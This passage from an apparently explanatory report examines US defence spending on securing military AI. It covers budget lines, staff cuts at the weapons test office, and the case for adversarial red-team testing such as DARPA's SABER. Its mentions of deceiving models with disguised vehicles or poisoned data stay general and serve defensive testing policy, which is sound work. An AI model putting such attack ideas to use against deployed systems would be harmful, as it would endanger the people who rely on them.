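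Other spending is hard to separate from the purchase of AI. The department plans to put the AI Arsenal in "secure, hardened data centers", so part of that $46 billion is for security. It also promises resources to evaluate its AI tools and to "test and validate new autonomous systems", but the overview gives no figure for this work. The identifiable spending is tiny, but the documents do not give enough detail to establish whether the total is too.

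Comparing years is also hard because the department is merging budget lines. In fiscal 2026, the Army had three research lines with AI and machine learning in their titles, totalling $68.2 million. It requested nothing for any of them in 2027. The Army probably moved the money into broader lines, though it may have stopped the work. Someone who searched only for those titles would conclude that Army AI research had ended, even though the department requested a record sum for AI that year.

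These figures also cover only the United States, so they do not show whether Britain or other European countries spend a larger share on AI security. In its overview, the Department of War asks allies to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence, but an ally could meet that target without testing any models.

### Staff cuts at the test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks how the armed services test major weapons and reports to Congress. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress created it more than 40 years ago because of concern that the services were not testing weapons properly and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. The office also covers autonomous weapons, and DARPA hopes to pass SABER's methods on to it.

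In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46, Military Times (2025) reported. The new total consists of 30 civilian posts (down from 82), 15 military posts (up from 12) and one senior leader. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days, although managers could request a review if they needed particular contractors, according to The Washington Times (2025).

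Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He presented the order as a way to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office (2)* (2025). A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the memo did not explain who had done the review, why the office would keep exactly 30 civilians, or where the $300 million figure came from.

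The staff cut alone cannot explain the $300 million saving, because each of the 48 posts the order removed would have had to cost more than $6 million a year. Most of the saving would have to come from contractors and the testing they supported. Congress approved $336.1 million for fiscal 2026, only slightly less than the $348.7 million for 2025. The request for 2027 is $224 million below the 2026 figure, a cut of two thirds but still well short of $300 million.

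Live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at vehicles and other equipment to see how well they protect their crews, would lose the most. Its line in the office's account falls from $108.1 million to $11.0 million. Another $9.0 million for live-fire testing appears elsewhere in the R-1, and counting it reduces the office's overall cut from 67 per cent to 64. The main line, for operational testing, falls from $151.5 million to $101.4 million. The cut to operational testing probably matters more for AI, because live-fire testing of a drone would not reveal that a painted truck can fool it.

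Former officials disagree about how much harm the cuts will do. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), some said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, because the services still do the testing. Others said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that weapons might reach the forces faster, but at the risk of losing an independent check. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, called the reduction "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*, an opinion article, predicts that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cut saves.

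The first group's argument is more convincing for familiar faults than for adversarial attacks. The services have tested engines and armour for generations and know what to look for. They have much less practice at deceiving a model, so an outside reviewer who asked whether anyone had tried would be more useful. But the office lacked well-developed methods for this even before the cut; DARPA started SABER because nobody in the department had them. The cut may therefore harm future AI testing more than the office's existing work.

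The department is not cutting testing as a whole. In the R-1, one line for research on testing technology rises from $1.7 billion in fiscal 2026 to $3.8 billion in the 2027 request, and another for investment in testing facilities rises from $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The overview mentions hypersonic weapons as a testing priority, so much of this money may be unrelated to AI. Better test ranges would help red teams, but someone would still have to send the teams there and ask the developers to explain the results.

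It is harder to tell what has happened to testing at the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the team writing standards for assessing models. In the R-1, funding for research lines that carry the office's name fell from $349.5 million in 2025 to $14.1 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $11.2 million. The office is central to the department's AI strategy, so the department has probably moved most of the money to lines with other names. The R-1 does not list staff, so it does not show whether the office has kept its testers.

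### Audits

An audit could answer some of the questions that the budget leaves open. An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) concerns a review of the test office by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Auditors with access to the test office's files could find out how many weapons it reviewed before and after the cut. For AI security, they would also need to ask how many of those reviews included an attempt to deceive a model, because a smaller office might review almost as many weapons as before but drop the unusual tests.

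The review of AI security practices that section 1512 required could have covered more of the department, but the department conducts that review itself, so it lacks the independence of a GAO review.

The department also wants $1.7 billion in 2027 for work on its financial audit, 15 times the request for the test office. It hopes to get a clean opinion from its auditors by the end of 2028, meaning that its accounts present its finances fairly. That would make the budget figures more trustworthy, but it would not show whether a drone can recognise a truck disguised with stripes.

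### How a threat gets a budget

A new item in the defence budget usually needs an office to sponsor it and a written requirement stating what the forces lack. The sponsor then has to persuade other officials, and later Congress, that the item deserves money more than competing items do, which is much easier with evidence of damage.

Drone warfare has visible evidence of damage, dedicated organisations and its own budget lines. Jules Hurst, the department's acting comptroller, told reporters that it was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). He could point to wars in which drones destroy equipment on camera every day. A new joint task force is responsible for countering small drones, and its development line in the R-1 grows from $6.5 million in 2026 to $580.3 million in the 2027 request. Funding for the group in charge of autonomous warfare rises from $225.9 million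 to $54.6 billion, although nearly all of that depends on the separate bill for mandatory money.

Several groups could sponsor work on attacks against AI, but none is the obvious choice. A poisoned dataset could be a matter for the Chief Digital and AI Office, for network defenders or for the programme that bought the model. Evidence of the risk is also thin, partly because so few people look for it. A programme office has little reason to pay for testing a detector until someone shows that it fails, which itself requires a test.

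A single field test can break this circle. Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *AI Security*, describe an experimental US Air Force model for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. It seemed 90 per cent accurate, but was perhaps 25 per cent accurate in field tests. The developers had trained it on missiles at an oblique angle, and it failed on vertical ones. The Air Force never deployed it. No enemy caused the failure, but the test gave officials a measure of it and a reason to act before the model could do harm.

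Backing from an influential body can also help secure resources. Jane Pinelis, who was responsible for testing AI at the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had been trying to persuade the Pentagon to take the defence of AI more seriously. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018, then made much the same arguments in its reports. In its final report of March 2021, it said that the threat was "not hypothetical" and that attacks were already affecting commercial systems. According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, the commission's reports persuaded Congress to give experts like Pinelis more resources.

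Siva Kumar and Anderson nevertheless complained in 2023 that very few government bodies or companies had invested in securing AI, although many had responded to calls to adopt it. They don't say how much of the new money went to AI security. They write that Congress authorised $740.5 million for a vast number of defence programmes in 2021, but this looks like a slip for $740.5 billion, the size of the whole defence bill. Their complaint is therefore useful as the opinion of two specialists in attacks on AI, who had an interest in more spending on the subject, but it doesn't measure spending.

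### When low spending makes sense

A small budget for countering adversarial attacks may be right, since armies have seldom met them. The department spends money on counter-drone weapons because drones kill people, and it would be foolish to delay that spending until it had equally good evidence about every other threat. RAND's researchers expected most opponents to choose cheaper methods than computed attacks, and field trials of adversarial patches have mostly supported that expectation. Moving $500 million from counter-drone weapons to hardened models on today's evidence could well lead to more deaths.

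That argument is weaker against spending on tests than against spending on protection. Suppose hardening a group of autonomous systems would cost $540 million, 1 per cent of the request for such systems. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance the systems have a serious weakness, which would cause an average of $5 billion in losses that hardening would prevent. The expected loss is then $250 million, so hardening all the systems would cost more than it would save on average.

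A test the size of the three SABER contracts would cost $12.6 million. If the test caught any weakness that existed, and the department hardened the systems only after it found one, the expected cost would be about $40 million, compared with $250 million with no test. If the test caught the weakness only half the time, the expected cost would be about $151 million, $99 million less than with no test.

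These figures are invented, and the result depends on the size of the loss. If enemies rarely exploited such weaknesses, the average loss might be only $1 billion. The expected cost would then be $50 million without a test and $51 million with the test that works half the time, so the test would not quite pay for itself. People who think the threat is remote can therefore reasonably oppose even some of the testing. But they would have to believe that both the chance of a weakness and the harm from it are low, and few public tests of fielded systems exist to support either belief.

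A second programme of SABER's size would not need a large budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's guidance for fiscal 2026 sets a $15 million threshold for reprogramming, which means moving money Congress approved for something else. Above that threshold, the department generally has to ask the defence committees first. The three SABER contracts are worth less than that, so officials might be able to fund a similar test during the year, though other rules could apply if it counted as a new programme. The main obstacle is that nobody wants such a test enough to take the money from another project.

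Larger-scale protection would have to wait for the annual budget. The department published its 2027 request in April 2026, two months before the first SABER field experiment was due. If the department keeps to that timetable, the ground-vehicle results could influence the 2028 request. The drone exercise is due to end around December 2027, so the earliest request its findings could affect is the one for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028.
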